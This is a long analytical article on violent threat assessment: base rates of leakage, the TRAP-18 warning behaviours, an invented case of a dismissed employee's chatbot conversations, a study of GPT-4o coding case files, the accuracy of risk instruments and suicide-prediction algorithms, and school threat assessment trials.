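Most attackers leaked their intent beforehand, but that doesn't mean most people who make similar statements will attack. Meehl and Rosen noticed the same confusion among clinicians. Suppose that in a population of ten million, 25 people will attack somebody within a year, and 14 of them tell someone first, which matches the FBI's 56%. Suppose also that one in a thousand of the others says much the same kind of thing, in anger, as a joke or in a bad week. Then about 10,000 people would say such things without attacking anyone, compared with 14 who would go on to attack.

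| | Will attack | Will not attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told someone of an intent to harm | 14 | 10,000 | 10,014 |
| Told nobody | 11 | 9,989,975 | 9,989,986 |

The attacker studies cover only the "Will attack" column, where 14 of 25 people leaked. Someone who hears a worrying remark needs to know how many of the people who make such remarks go on to attack. In the top row, 14 of 10,014 do, or about one in 715.

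The remark is still informative. In this example, a person who told nobody has about a one in 908,000 chance of attacking, and a person who made a remark has a risk about 1,270 times higher. Arguments about warning signs often go wrong because one side considers only this increase in risk, while the other considers only how few people who make such remarks go on to attack.

The most important number is the 10,000, which I made up. If one person in a hundred talked this way, about one in 7,100 of them would attack. If only one in 10,000 talked this way, one in 72 of them would. Interviewing more attackers would not narrow this range, because it depends entirely on how many people talk this way and never attack.

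Rumpf and colleagues report that a history of violence in the relationship preceded between 67% and 75% of partner homicides, but that far less than 1% of violent relationships ended in a death. Predicting murder from such a history would therefore be wrong more than 99 times in 100, although partner violence is serious enough to justify acting on it without that prediction.

The best-known figures on violent thoughts come from students. Kenrick and Sheets, in *Homicidal Fantasies* (1993), asked American undergraduates whether they had ever fantasised about killing someone, and most of the men and most of the women said they had. Few of them would have told anyone at the time. People now type some of these thoughts into chatbots, so a chatbot may receive ordinary thoughts that friends and teachers never heard.

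In *The Base Rate Study* (2020), Clemmow and colleagues surveyed members of the general public about supposed risk factors and indicators for violent extremism, to provide a comparison for studies that sample only terrorists. They found the indicators among ordinary people too. An indicator that is common in both groups is little help in identifying terrorists, even if many terrorists share it.

The active shooters studied by Silver and colleagues had each shown between four and five worrying behaviours on average, such as conflict with other people or confused thinking. The researchers acknowledge that they compared only mental health and suicidal behaviour with the general population, and they ask readers not to treat the worrying behaviours as predictive. Nearly half of the shooters had shown suicidal thoughts or behaviour at some time before the attack, far above the 4% of adults who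 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2015, although the two figures cover different periods. The researchers could confirm a diagnosed mental illness in a quarter of the shooters, while an estimated 46% of American adults meet the criteria for one at some point in their lives. These two figures measure different things, since many people who meet the criteria never see a doctor, but they give no support to the idea that a diagnosis distinguishes shooters from other people.

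Fein and Vossekuil write that American police and security officers intervene each year with thousands of people who show an unusual or inappropriate interest in a public figure. The Secret Service's project found 74 attacks and near-attacks in 48 years, or about 1.5 a year. Some of those interventions will have prevented an attack, but probably only a small fraction did.

Rumpf and colleagues are more hopeful about leakage than this suggests. They use a wider term, "leaking", which also includes direct threats, preparation and a fascination with earlier attacks, and they describe it as rare in the general population but present before almost all school shootings and terrorist attacks. If so, it would be a much better warning sign than a diagnosis or a bad temper. But they accept that leaking is more frequent than fatal attacks, and that assessors need criteria to distinguish people who act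 on it from those who don't. They cite two recent instruments for terrorism cases that separated these groups with satisfactory sensitivity and specificity, based on what people leaked and how. This is encouraging for assessing people who have already been singled out, but it isn't evidence that the instruments would work on everybody.

Remarks that precede an attack are hard to tell from those that don't, which helps explain why bystanders so often let them pass. Fiedler and colleagues read the investigation files on 11 German school attacks and found that classmates and teachers had attributed the warning signs to the situation or to normal adolescent behaviour. They were also reassured by details such as the student having no access to a weapon. In the FBI's cases, no bystander reported leakage to the police, although people had reported some other worrying behaviour in 41% of cases. These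 bystanders were wrong, but a study of 11 attacks leaves out the classrooms where somebody heard the same sort of remark, took it for a joke and was right.

### Whether the wording gives anything away

People who mean their threats may use violent language differently from the many harmless people who also use it. In *Perseus's Shield*, Hurt (2025) examined 14 real threat texts, some by writers who later committed violence and some by writers who did not. Those who did not act were more hostile, while those who did showed more "sensitivity to consensus reality", which roughly means that their writing took account of the world as other people see it.

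Hurt explains this as the result of two decisions. A person first weighs whether violence is desirable and feasible, and the outcome then influences whether they threaten it. Someone who has ruled out violence may have only words left and can make them as savage as they like, while a person who means to act has practical matters to think about. The explanation is appealing, and it fits the finding that people who threatened members of Congress were less likely to approach them.

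Fourteen texts can suggest such a pattern but not establish it. With so many features of language to compare, some will separate the two groups by chance in a sample this small. All 14 writers had also chosen to make a threat, so the result may not extend to people who talk about violence without threatening anybody, as in most worrying chats. This evidence is too weak to justify treating a calm tone as a danger sign, though it is reasonable to stop treating an angry tone as proof of danger.

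Computational researchers have plenty of text but almost no information about what its writers did next. In *Proceed with caution*, van der Vegt, Kleinberg and Gill (2023) put the lack of data first among four problems with using computational methods in threat assessment. The others are neglect of base rates, commercial tools that outsiders cannot inspect, and the goal of predicting violence, which they call a "utopia".

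The same researchers built one of the better-known tools, the Grievance Dictionary, and described for CREST how they made it. They asked experienced threat assessors what they look for in a text and arrived at 22 categories, such as weapons, desperation and planning. Then 2,318 people rated how well 20,502 words fitted those categories. The tool scores a text on each category by counting the words that fit it. Texts by lone-actor terrorists scored higher than posts on a right-wing extremist forum in every category except loneliness.

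The researchers do not claim that their comparison of manifestos with forum posts provides a method for finding terrorists. Their database holds only about 25 manifestos by lone-actor terrorists. Authors often write manifestos to justify an attack they have already decided on, so we would expect these documents to mention weapons and murder more than forum posts do. A program trained on this comparison could learn to recognise manifestos but fail to detect dangerous intent in a chat about a hated manager. Nobody knows which of the forum's members later committed violence, so the posts treated as harmless may include some written by attackers.

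The important comparison is between violent texts by people who went on to attack and violent texts by people who did not, and van der Vegt and her coauthors say they lack the data to make it. A current language model can follow irony and context that a word count misses, but a developer still needs examples from both groups to test whether the model can tell them apart.

Van der Vegt and her coauthors suggest that police and security services hold the missing material, which consists of messages that looked dangerous at the time, both those that led to violence and those that did not. Opening those files to researchers would help this work more than any other single step. However, the files include only messages that somebody thought worth reporting, and where the police intervened, no one can be sure whether the author would have acted.

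## Warning behaviours and how much of them a chat can show

Threat assessors can learn little from a remark alone, so they also look at what else the person is doing. Meloy, Hoffmann and colleagues (2012) sorted the signs into eight *warning behaviours*, patterns of conduct that suggest a rising risk of targeted violence, and illustrated them with cases of assassination, mass murder, stalking and terrorism. The Zurich threat management service uses the same eight. Two of them, leakage and direct threats, are forms of communication. The other six are mostly conduct or states of mind, which appear in a chat only if the user describes them or displays them in what they type.

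### The eight behaviours

The definitions below follow Guldimann and Meloy (2020), in *Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism*. The examples are invented.

- **Pathway**: researching, planning, preparing or carrying out an attack. A man with no case before the court goes there several mornings in a row to see when a certain judge arrives.
- **Fixation**: a growing, pathological preoccupation with a person or cause, while work and social life deteriorate. A woman who blames a surgeon for her father's death stops seeing her friends, loses her job and spends her nights on a file about him.
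- **Identification**: seeing oneself as a warrior, as the agent of a cause or as the successor of earlier attackers, or a close attachment to weapons and military gear. A student starts to dress like a school shooter and takes his name as a username.
- **Novel aggression**: a first act of violence, unrelated to the intended target, often to test whether one is capable of it. A man who has never been in a fight punches a stranger at a bus stop.
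- **Energy burst**: more frequent or more varied activity related to the target, even if each act is harmless, usually in the last hours, days or weeks. Someone who wrote to a politician once a month writes, phones and visits the office in a single week.
- **Leakage**: revealing the intended attack to a third party. A pupil warns a friend to stay at home on Thursday because he is going to shoot people.
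- **Last resort**: signs that the person feels they must act violently and must do it soon, often out of desperation. A man facing eviction gives away his dog and tells his brother that the landlord has left him only one way out.
- **Directly communicated threat**: a threat made to the target or the police beforehand. A man writes to his former wife that he will kill her.

One act can count as several warning behaviours. If a man tells a friend that he has been watching a house because he means to attack the owner, he has leaked his intent and revealed pathway behaviour. Some of the behaviours also occur in ordinary life. *Pathological fixation on shared beliefs*, a review of research on extreme beliefs, points out that people fixate on their spouses, children, sports teams and favourite celebrities, and that fixation alone does not predict violence.

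The behaviours tend to appear in a certain order. *Perceived Proximal Warning Behaviors in Cases of Severe Targeted Violence* (Ahlig, Allwinn and colleagues, 2025) examined court and police files on 11 German school attacks and coded only behaviours that someone had noticed beforehand. Fixation and identification came first, typically five to seven years before the attack, and energy bursts came last, at a median of 38 days before. In every case, someone had noticed another warning behaviour before the first leak or direct threat, which is a good reason not to wait for either.

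The long timescale is also a reason for caution. The earliest sign in the data is a fixation in a four-year-old. No one would open a case on a child that young, and the coders could recognise the fixation as a warning only because they knew what the child later did. They also counted some failures to react, such as not responding to attacks by others, as fixation on an injustice.

### The TRAP-18

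Meloy built the eight behaviours into the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol, or TRAP-18, an instrument for assessing people who may be planning a terrorist attack alone. It adds ten *distal characteristics*, which usually take longer to develop:

- a personal grievance joined to moral outrage
- an ideology that justifies violence
- rejection by an extremist or other group
- dependence on online communities
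- a career setback
- a hardening of thought and emotion
- failure to form a lasting sexual relationship
- mental disorder
- tactical creativity
- a history of planned criminal violence

The assessor marks each of the 18 as present or absent. If a person shows only distal characteristics, Guldimann and Meloy recommend monitoring the case because a threat may be developing. If the person shows even one warning behaviour, the threat may already be immediate, and they recommend active management, such as interviewing the person and their family and checking records. They describe this rule as a hypothesis. They would also actively manage someone with a grievance, an ideology and hardened thinking but no known warning behaviour.

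According to the publisher's page on the instrument, MHS's *TRAP-18*, assessors should not count the indicators to set a level of risk. Researchers have often counted them anyway, because a total is easy to test. Part of the evidence is therefore about a score that assessors are not supposed to use, and assessors still use their judgement for the final weighing of factors.

### Comparisons with people who did not attack

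The most useful studies compare attackers with people who worried somebody and did not attack.

| Attackers | Comparison group | More common among the attackers |
|---|---|---|
| German school attackers | Students who made threats but had no intent to attack (31 people in both groups together) | Pathway, fixation, identification, novel aggression, last resort |
| 33 North American terrorists | 23 people of national security concern whose risk the authorities managed | Pathway, identification, energy burst, last resort |
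| 30 violent "sovereign citizens", American anti-government extremists | 28 who committed only non-violent crimes | Pathway, identification, leakage, last resort |
| 133 people who made a threat and later used violence | 124 who made a threat and did not | All eight, but direct threats only slightly |

Pathway, identification and last resort separated the groups in all four comparisons. Leakage did so in only two, and the 33 terrorists had made direct threats less often than the people they were compared with. A text classifier could pick up leakage and direct threats most easily, but the evidence for them is less consistent than for the other three.

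The finding about direct threats may partly reflect how people entered the comparison group. Someone who threatens a target attracts the attention of the authorities, who then manage the case, so people who make threats are likely to end up among the 23. Some of those 23 might have attacked if the authorities had not intervened.

In Challacombe and Lucas's study of 58 sovereign citizens, classifying people by their total number of indicators was correct 75.9% of the time. Calling all of them violent would have been correct 52% of the time, so the total helped. But about half the people in this study were violent, and the share among chatbot users is far smaller.

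The last row of the table comes from the largest of the four studies, Almond, Zamany and colleagues (2026), in *Warning Behaviors of Explicit Threateners*. They paid online workers in the United States and Canada who said they had threatened someone to fill in a survey about what they did before and afterwards. The counts give a likelihood ratio for each behaviour:

| Behaviour | Later violent | Not violent | Likelihood ratio |
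|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage | 61% | 14% | 4.4 |
| Pathway | 68% | 19% | 3.7 |
| Last resort | 61% | 19% | 3.3 |
| Fixation | 67% | 31% | 2.2 |
| Direct threat | 83% | 73% | 1.1 |

These ratios are modest. In the invented example of the chatbot with 100 million users, an account flagged by both the classifier and the reviewer still had odds of about 1 to 112 of belonging to a planner. Evidence of pathway behaviour, at a ratio of 3.7, would raise those odds to about 1 to 30. The actual improvement would be smaller if, as is likely, the reviewer had already considered the same evidence.

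The survey may also exaggerate the differences. It counted pushing and spitting as violence. Respondents answered every question from memory in one sitting, so those inclined to tick "yes" would report both more warning behaviours and more violence. Almond and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Some answers are also hard to believe, as 24 of the 257 respondents reported an actual or attempted homicide.

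The survey is stronger evidence against the rule that one warning behaviour calls for active management. At least 73% of the people who never became violent had threatened their target, which would have been enough to meet the rule. Meloy designed the rule for suspected terrorists, and a company that applied it to everyone who sounds threatening would have to manage nearly all of them.

### Agreement between raters, and gaps in the file

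Researchers measure agreement between raters with *kappa*, which is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance. In a study of 22 European terrorists by Meloy and his coworkers, kappa averaged 0.895. Challacombe and Lucas, who are independent of Meloy, reported 0.76. In a later study by Vargen and Challacombe, a related measure ranged from 0.20 to 0.63, so raters do not always agree well.

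Two raters can agree about a file even when it leaves out most of what happened. All 11 attackers in the German files had shown pathway behaviour, fixation, identification and leakage. Abel and colleagues, who used public sources on 20 American school attackers, found pathway behaviour in 15% of them, fixation in 5%, identification in 25% and leakage in 65%. Ahlig and colleagues attribute the difference to the sources and perhaps to culture. The sources are probably the main reason, because planning an attack is itself pathway behaviour. A chat log is also incomplete, so when a reviewer marks a behaviour "absent", it may only mean that the user never mentioned it.

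People whose preparations are visible may also be easier to stop. Among 111 lone-actor terrorists, investigators could detect pathway behaviour in 93% of the 44 whose plots failed and 72% of the 67 who carried out their attacks.

Meloy's group produced much of this evidence, and he earns money from the instrument. Guldimann and Meloy acknowledge the risk of bias when developers test their own tools. The two comparisons by other researchers found broadly similar results, which is reassuring, but all four comparisons began with a known outcome and looked back. Ahlig and colleagues add that nobody has measured how common the warning behaviours are in the general population.

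### The Tree of Life attack

On 27 October 2018 a gunman killed 11 people at the Tree of Life synagogue in Pittsburgh. *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack* (Amman, Kupper and Meloy, 2026) found 13 of the TRAP-18's 18 indicators in his case, including every warning behaviour except novel aggression and a direct threat. The gunman had planned the attack for about six months and kept it secret.

His only clear leakage was a post on the social network Gab about one minute before the attack. He had posted there 627 times that year. Many of the posts expressed hatred of Jews, and one was what Amman and colleagues call a veiled threat, but none before the last one announced an attack.

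He showed six of the eight warning behaviours, but only the fixation would have been clear to someone reading his account before the day of the attack, and his hatred was not unusual on that site. The evidence for last resort is the same final post and what he shouted during the shooting. The energy burst consists mainly of what he did that morning. Much of the evidence for identification comes from what he said after his arrest, and he hid his preparations.

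His posting also shows how little a change in online activity can prove. It reached its highest monthly total in October, then fell in the final week and stopped the day before the attack. Under the current definition, an energy burst involves more activity offline and less online. A reviewer who sees only the account could therefore read a busy month as rising interest and a quiet week as the last stage of preparation.

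Hindsight affected some of the coding. Amman and colleagues marked fixation as present although they found none of the usual decline in work or social life. They marked creativity as present partly because the attack was the deadliest of its kind in American history, which nobody could have known in advance. They accept that coding a past case is quite different from assessing a live one, but argue that the attacker's long-term characteristics would have justified a closer look if a trained assessor had noticed them.

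He also went online to learn about the building and when it was busiest. A person might now use a chatbot for that, and the company running it would then hold evidence of pathway behaviour that his posts never contained. But visitors also ask every day when a synagogue holds its services.

### A dismissed employee's chats over three weeks

In an invented case, a company dismisses Tom, a warehouse supervisor, for falsifying stock records. He says his manager, Ruth, did it and blamed him.

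In the first week he asks a chatbot to help him write an appeal. Most evenings he brings up Ruth again, whatever he first asked about. In the second week he asks whether people's home addresses are public and writes that he understands why some people go on a rampage at work. He also says he smashed a door at home and had never done anything like that before. In the third week he goes from one chat a day to six, many of them after midnight. He asks when the office closes on Friday, says he has emailed Ruth that she will pay for this, and writes that he is going to make her suffer as he has. He writes that if Friday goes badly, he has nothing left.

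| Behaviour | In Tom's chats | An innocent explanation | Evidence from outside the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway | Questions about home addresses and closing time | He has to send legal papers and return a laptop | Whether he has bought a weapon or followed Ruth |
| Fixation | Nearly every chat returns to Ruth | His appeal is about her conduct | Whether he still sees friends and looks for work |
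| Identification | He understands people who go on rampages | He is angry, or has been reading the news | Whether he collects weapons or praises attackers elsewhere |
| Novel aggression | He smashed a door | He lost his temper once, or made it up | What his family and police records say |
| Energy burst | Six chats a day instead of one | His appeal hearing is on Friday | Whether he also calls or visits the office more |
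| Leakage | He will make Ruth suffer | He hopes she will lose her job | What he has told other people |
| Last resort | He has nothing left if Friday goes badly | He is frightened about money | His state of mind, including any thoughts of suicide |
| Direct threat | He told Ruth she will pay | He wants compensation | The email itself |

A man with a hearing on Friday will think about his opponent constantly, work harder as the date approaches and despair at the thought of losing. That is also the sequence the typology associates with an approaching attack. Because the hearing could innocently explain several of these signs, a reviewer who treated them as independent evidence and multiplied their likelihood ratios would greatly overstate the danger.

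For the same reason, a single outside fact could change the assessment. If Tom's former employer says there is no hearing on Friday, the innocent explanations for his question about closing time, his late-night chats and his despair all fail.

Fixation, leakage and last resort are the easiest to see in a chat, because people express them in words. The company knows about Tom's broken door and his email only from what he tells it, which might be false or incomplete. Fixation and energy bursts also involve change over time, and if Tom opened his account after he lost his job, the company has no earlier chats to compare his behaviour with.

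To explain how the Zurich police assess a report, Guldimann and colleagues use a similar combination: a remark about understanding people who run amok, a search for private addresses, and a dismissal. The officers consider these together and ask the person who raised the alarm why they did so and what their relationship with the suspect is. In Tom's case, the chatbot could ask him what is happening on Friday. The company could learn something from either an ordinary or an evasive answer, though he could lie.

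### Whether telling a chatbot counts as leakage

Tom's statement that he will make Ruth suffer counts as leakage only if the chatbot, or the company behind it, is a third party, and definitions differ on this point. For the wider category of leaking, Rumpf and colleagues require behaviour that people who might disapprove could observe early enough to intervene. A chat on a service with human reviewers arguably meets that test, even if Tom believes it is private. Ahlig and colleagues counted only what another person actually noticed. By their rule, Tom's words would be closer to a diary entry until a reviewer opened the conversation, at which point they would become leakage.

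People confide in a chatbot as they might in a diary, but because it answers, they also use it to find things out. Tom is confiding when he writes that he hates her, but when he asks about home addresses he is doing research, which is part of the pathway. One message can do both. It therefore makes sense to classify each message by what the user wants from it, and to treat a request for information about a target as possible pathway behaviour even if the user has never stated an intent.

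### AI coding of case material

Acklin, Topping and colleagues, including Meloy, tested whether an AI model could code a TRAP-18 case in *Pioneering Artificial Intelligence Integration Into Forensic Risk Assessment* (2025). They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since surpassed by much stronger ones, a short guide to the instrument and an anonymised case file of 2,850 words. The file described a man with severe paranoid psychosis and personal grievances but no political ideology. Two of the coauthors coded the case separately.

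The model and both human raters agreed on all eight warning behaviours. They judged that fixation, leakage and a direct threat were present and that the other five were absent. The humans took two and a half to three hours each, and the model took less than two minutes. Agreement was weaker on the ten distal characteristics. Kappa was 0.58 between the two humans, 0.62 between the model and one of them, and 0.23 between the model and the other. The humans disagreed about whether sending emails and posting on social media amounted to dependence on an online community, and whether a man who had married four times had failed to form a lasting bond. Vague definitions probably also explain part of the model's disagreement with the humans.

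The researchers then ran the model five more times on the same material. Only two runs exactly matched the human coding of the warning behaviours. Of the other three, one missed the fixation, one added identification and one added last resort. The researchers had asked for a temperature of zero, the setting that makes a model's output least random, but they did so in the prompt, which does not normally change the setting in ChatGPT. They acknowledge that the model may not have applied it.

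For this man, the differences would not have changed the result of the rule about active management, because leakage and the direct threat were present every time. In a case with only one doubtful sign, such differences could decide the result. Identification and last resort are among the four behaviours that Amman and colleagues associate with high or imminent risk, so an error in either could matter more than an error elsewhere.

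This study covers one case, and newer models may well be more consistent. A more lasting limitation is that a person had already collected the relevant facts and written them up. Three weeks of Tom's chats would contain recipes, half-finished letters and jokes, with no investigator's notes on whether the hearing was real. The study also measured agreement with two raters rather than with what the man went on to do, so a model could match expert coders on every item and still be no better than they are at predicting who will attack.

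## How assessors reach a judgement, and how accurate they are

Suppose Ruth, the manager Tom blames for his dismissal, takes his email to a specialist police unit like those in Zurich. The officers will probably never see his chats, but they can find out within a day whether there really is a hearing on Friday.

### Tom's case, from report to reassessment

The sequence below follows the Zurich practice that Guldimann and colleagues describe. The details about Tom are invented.

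Ruth makes the report herself, and an officer asks her a standard set of questions about the email, the dismissal and how she knows Tom. If she worked for a hospital, a court or a school, she could first have spoken to one of nearly 600 contact people in such institutions, who can discuss a case with the police without naming anyone.

The officers then decide whether to open a case. Tom may just be an angry man pursuing a complaint, as he is entitled to do, so they open one only if his words or conduct give serious grounds to fear violence in the foreseeable future. They also take any urgent steps, such as asking Ruth's employer to let her work from home on Friday.

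Before speaking to Tom, the assessors form provisional explanations of what is driving him and note the known risk factors and missing facts. He may be preparing hard for a hearing, or he may have given up on it. They use the interview to test these explanations. An officer usually phones first to agree on a place to meet. Forensic psychologists or psychiatrists come along if the danger looks high or unclear, if the case has dragged on, or if the assessors suspect a mental illness. More than 80% of the people the Zurich units approach agree to at least one conversation, according to internal police figures.

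The officers compare Tom's answers with what other people know. His former employer can confirm the hearing, and his brother can describe how Tom has changed. His doctor can speak to them once Tom waives confidentiality. In Security Management's *Pathway to Violence or Pathway to Hope*, Karie Gibson, who heads an FBI threat assessment unit, advises assessors to "collect the dots before you connect the dots". When her unit studies past attacks, it often finds that several people had each noticed something, but nobody had combined their observations.

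They also need to know whether Tom has a gun or could get one. Asking about this can be easier for an officer who knows firearms well, because that knowledge can help build some trust with a man who likes guns.

The officers also look for protective factors, which make violence less likely. Examples are a close friend, a child or a realistic prospect of work. Guldimann and colleagues point out that the same trait can be both a risk factor and a protective factor. The persistence that leads a man to bombard an office with complaints could also help him find a job.

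Two specialists then usually write an opinion on the short-term risk, including what they still don't know and how unsure they are. The plan that follows covers particular scenarios, such as who will call Tom that evening if he loses on Friday, and what would make the police act faster. The officers might help him find legal advice or treatment. They also try to respond promptly when he keeps an appointment or asks for help, so that he does not learn that only threats get him attention. After Friday they assess him again, because the hearing will have changed his situation whether he wins or loses.

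### Intuition, scores and structured judgement

Assessors can combine such facts in several ways. One is unaided judgement, in which a clinician forms an opinion without a set procedure. *Violence risk assessment as a medical intervention* describes this as quick, flexible and focused on the individual, and as the traditional approach for many years. Its structure varies between clinicians.

Actuarial instruments work more like insurance. Researchers find which facts were associated with later violence in a large group and give each a weight. An assessor adds up a person's points, and a fixed rule turns the total into a probability. For example, a scale might give three points for an earlier violent offence, two for being under 25 and one for losing a job. Tom is 45, has no record and has lost his job, so he scores one. Buying a rifle on Thursday wouldn't change his score, because the scale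 doesn't count it.

Guldimann and colleagues find actuarial instruments of limited use in threat management because they leave out changing risk and protective factors and possible scenarios, though some do include factors that change. They prefer structured professional judgement, in which an assessor rates a fixed list of factors and then uses judgement to weigh them. The TRAP-18 and the HCR-20, a widely used guide to assessing violence risk, both work this way. The assessor considers how each factor matters in this case, explains what might lead the person to violence, and writes a plan. The result is typically a rating of low, moderate or high.

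Critics complain that assessors still combine the facts informally, according to *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment*, and *“Don’t know” scores should be considered when assessing violence risk for youth* warns that discretion may let in bias. The method is also slow. A first assessment with the HCR-20 usually takes 15 person-hours, according to *Assessment of violence risk in 440 psychiatric patients in China*. At that pace, assessing the roughly one million flags from the invented classifier in the chatbot example would take about 8,100 people working full time for a year.

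CREST describes an experiment in which threat assessors and laypeople judged three fictitious cases involving domestic, workplace and public figure violence. The two groups rated the danger about equally, but the professionals agreed more with one another and, when they could ask for more information, asked for more relevant facts. Nobody could check either group's accuracy because the cases had no outcome. If knowing what to ask next is a large part of the professionals' skill, they lose much of their advantage when they can only read a chat log.

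### Barefoot v. Estelle and what studies have found since

The US Supreme Court considered psychiatric predictions of violence in *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983). A Texas jury had convicted Thomas Barefoot of murdering a police officer. Before it could sentence him to death, it had to decide whether he would probably commit further violence. Two psychiatrists who had never examined him testified that he would. One, James Grigson, put the probability at "one hundred percent and absolute". The American Psychiatric Association told the Court that psychiatrists' long-term predictions of violence were wrong about two times out of three.

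The Court allowed the testimony anyway. The majority observed that nobody claimed psychiatrists were always wrong, "only most of the time", and trusted cross-examination to expose weak predictions. Justice Blackmun dissented, arguing that such testimony was too unreliable for a decision about a man's life. Texas executed Barefoot in 1984.

Predictions of violence that are wrong two times out of three have a precision of one third. If a tenth of a group will be violent, that is a real improvement on picking people at random, which would be right one time in ten. No study supported Grigson's certainty, and a jury that heard it had little way of knowing how often such predictions failed.

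Instruments have since replaced much of this guesswork. In 2012, Seena Fazel of Oxford University and his colleagues pooled studies of the most common instruments. The studies covered 24,827 people in 13 countries, 24% of whom offended over an average of 50 months, according to National Elf Service's *Risk assessment tools do not accurately predict the risk of repeat offending*. Palo Alto University reports that 41% of the people classified as high risk went on to commit a violent offence, compared with 9% of those classified as low risk. Actuarial instruments and structured professional judgement did not differ significantly.

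People labelled high-risk were therefore about four and a half times as likely to offend as those labelled low-risk, but most of them did not offend. Medical Xpress (2012) reports that Fazel's team concluded the instruments could roughly classify groups but could not "safely determine criminal prognosis in an individual case". The 41% figure also depends on offending being common in the population studied.

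For a long time, the evidence on whether the instruments beat unaided judgement was poor. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues found that none of the earlier systematic reviews had compared the two directly. Two thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or before, and 89% had serious flaws. Many used court or administrative decisions as a substitute for clinicians' judgements.

The newest meta-analysis fixes the main problem by including only direct comparisons of instruments with unaided judgement. Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025), in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, pooled 31 studies with 45,673 judgements of risk. The instruments predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than unaided judgement, and the advantage held after the researchers allowed for bias in the studies.

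This is good evidence for using a list, but weaker evidence for structured professional judgement as assessors are supposed to practise it, because the comparison used total scores and not the assessor's final rating. With so many judgements, even a fairly small advantage could be statistically significant. The outcome was offending in general, and nobody has comparable data on planned attacks because they are too rare.

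### Why a good AUC can go with low precision

Suicide is rare too, but hospitals and death registers record enough cases to test predictions properly. Suicide prediction is therefore a better guide to what a chat classifier could achieve than prediction of general violence.

Researchers often summarize such a test by its *AUC* (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen real case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

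Unlike precision, the AUC does not depend on the base rate, because it compares one case with one harmless person. At an AUC of 0.80, a random harmless person outscores a random case one time in five. If a clinic has ten harmless patients for every case, about two of them will outscore the case on average. With 1,000 harmless patients for every case, about 200 will. Among the invented chatbot's 100 million users, even at an AUC of 0.99, about a million harmless people would outscore a planner on average.

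*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies with 35 million records. A cohort study follows a whole group of patients, while a case-control study picks out people with the outcome and compares them with people without it.

| What the algorithms predicted | Type of study | AUC | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Precision |
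|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | Cohort | 0.69 | 45% | 5% | 6% |
| Self-harm treated in hospital | Cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 5% | 17% |
| Self-harm treated in hospital | Case-control | 0.93 | 82% | 9% | 16% |

The bottom row has by far the best AUC but slightly lower precision than the row above it. Its algorithms caught more real cases but also flagged more harmless people, and at a base rate of about 2% these effects nearly cancel out. Precision depends on performance at the threshold in use, while the AUC averages over every threshold, including ones nobody would choose.

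Spittal and colleagues calculated these precision figures with realistic base rates. Precision can look far higher in case-control studies that calculate it from their own samples. In Edgcomb's 2023 study of children in emergency departments, the researchers selected a sample in which 47% had harmed themselves, and 90% of the algorithm's flags were right. At a base rate of 2.1%, about 18% of its flags would be right. Testing a chat classifier on a set that is half threats and half harmless messages will inflate its precision in the same way.

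A 2018 cohort study by Simon and coworkers gives a more realistic estimate of accuracy. It used an algorithm to predict suicide within 90 days from about 3.6 million records of patients with mental health visits. The algorithm caught 48% of the suicides and wrongly flagged only 4.4% of the other records, but just 0.3% of its flags were correct.

The same test has lower precision over a shorter period because the base rate is lower. About 6.5% of people who leave a psychiatric hospital harm themselves within a year, but only 2.1% do so within four weeks. A threat assessor who uses a test to forecast the coming days will therefore get lower precision than one who uses it to forecast the coming year.

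Spittal and colleagues conclude that the algorithms are no better than older questionnaires and too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets intensive treatment. They judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias. They recommend assessing the needs of every patient treated in hospital for self-harm and offering effective aftercare, instead of reserving help for those with high scores.

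Most of these algorithms used health records and fairly simple methods, and a current language model that reads the clinical notes might do better. But at the 0.7% base rate for suicide in these studies, it would need a likelihood ratio of about 140 for half its flags to be right, and the algorithms' pooled ratio was 9.9.

### Transient and substantive threats in schools

The largest body of evidence on how people practise threat assessment comes from schools. Dewey Cornell, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, began developing a model for schools in 2001. At the time, many American schools had zero-tolerance policies and removed any pupil who made a threat, whatever the pupil had meant.

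Cornell's model turns on one distinction. A *transient* threat is a joke, a figure of speech or an outburst that the pupil can explain or apologise for, leaving no intent to harm anyone. If staff cannot settle the matter in that way, they treat the threat as *substantive* and take precautions. Cornell (2025), in *Why Our Schools Need Behavioral Threat Assessment and How It Works*, sets out five steps:

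1. Interview the pupil, the intended victim and any witnesses, write down the exact words, and decide whether there was a threat at all.
2. Try to resolve it as transient.
3. If that fails, protect and warn the intended victim, look for a way to settle the conflict, and discipline the pupil where appropriate. A threat to hit or fight someone counts as serious. A threat to kill, rape or badly injure someone counts as very serious.
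4. For a very serious threat, screen the pupil for mental health needs, involve the police and write a safety plan.
5. Carry out the plan, stay in contact with the pupil and revise it as needed.

In the interview, staff ask exactly what the pupil said and did, what they meant, how they think the other person feels about it, and what they are going to do now.

Cornell trains staff with four versions of a case in which a boy called Ben has reportedly said he is going to kill another boy, Caleb. In the first, the witnesses misheard a conversation about a video game. In the second, Ben was angry about a basketball game and is sorry, and the witnesses back him up, so the threat is transient. In the third, he expects a fight if Caleb keeps taunting him, so the threat is serious. In the fourth, he denies saying anything, but the school's police officer knows the boys belong to rival gangs and has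 heard that Ben has a gun.

Assessors do not always agree on how serious a threat is. In *Student Threat Assessment as a Safe and Supportive Prevention Strategy*, Cornell and Maeng (2020) report that researchers reclassified 148 cases from the schools' written accounts and agreed with the schools 70% of the time (kappa = 0.53). In 28 of the 32 disagreements they examined, school staff had taken the threat more seriously than the researchers. Cornell and Maeng suspect that staff confused a serious breach of discipline with a serious danger, but staff had met the pupils, so they may sometimes have been right.

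### The randomised trial

*Student Threat Assessment as a Method of Reducing Student Suspensions* (Cornell and Lovegrove, 2012) describes a trial in 40 schools in one district. Twenty schools were randomly assigned to receive training in the threat assessment model, and the other 20 served as controls, waiting a year for the training. During that year, staff identified 201 pupils who had made threats, 100 in the trained schools and 101 in the control schools.

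| What happened to the pupil | Trained schools | Control schools |
|---|---|---|
| Received counselling | 56% | 25% |
| Parents came to a meeting | 75% | 55% |
| Long-term suspension | 25% | 49% |
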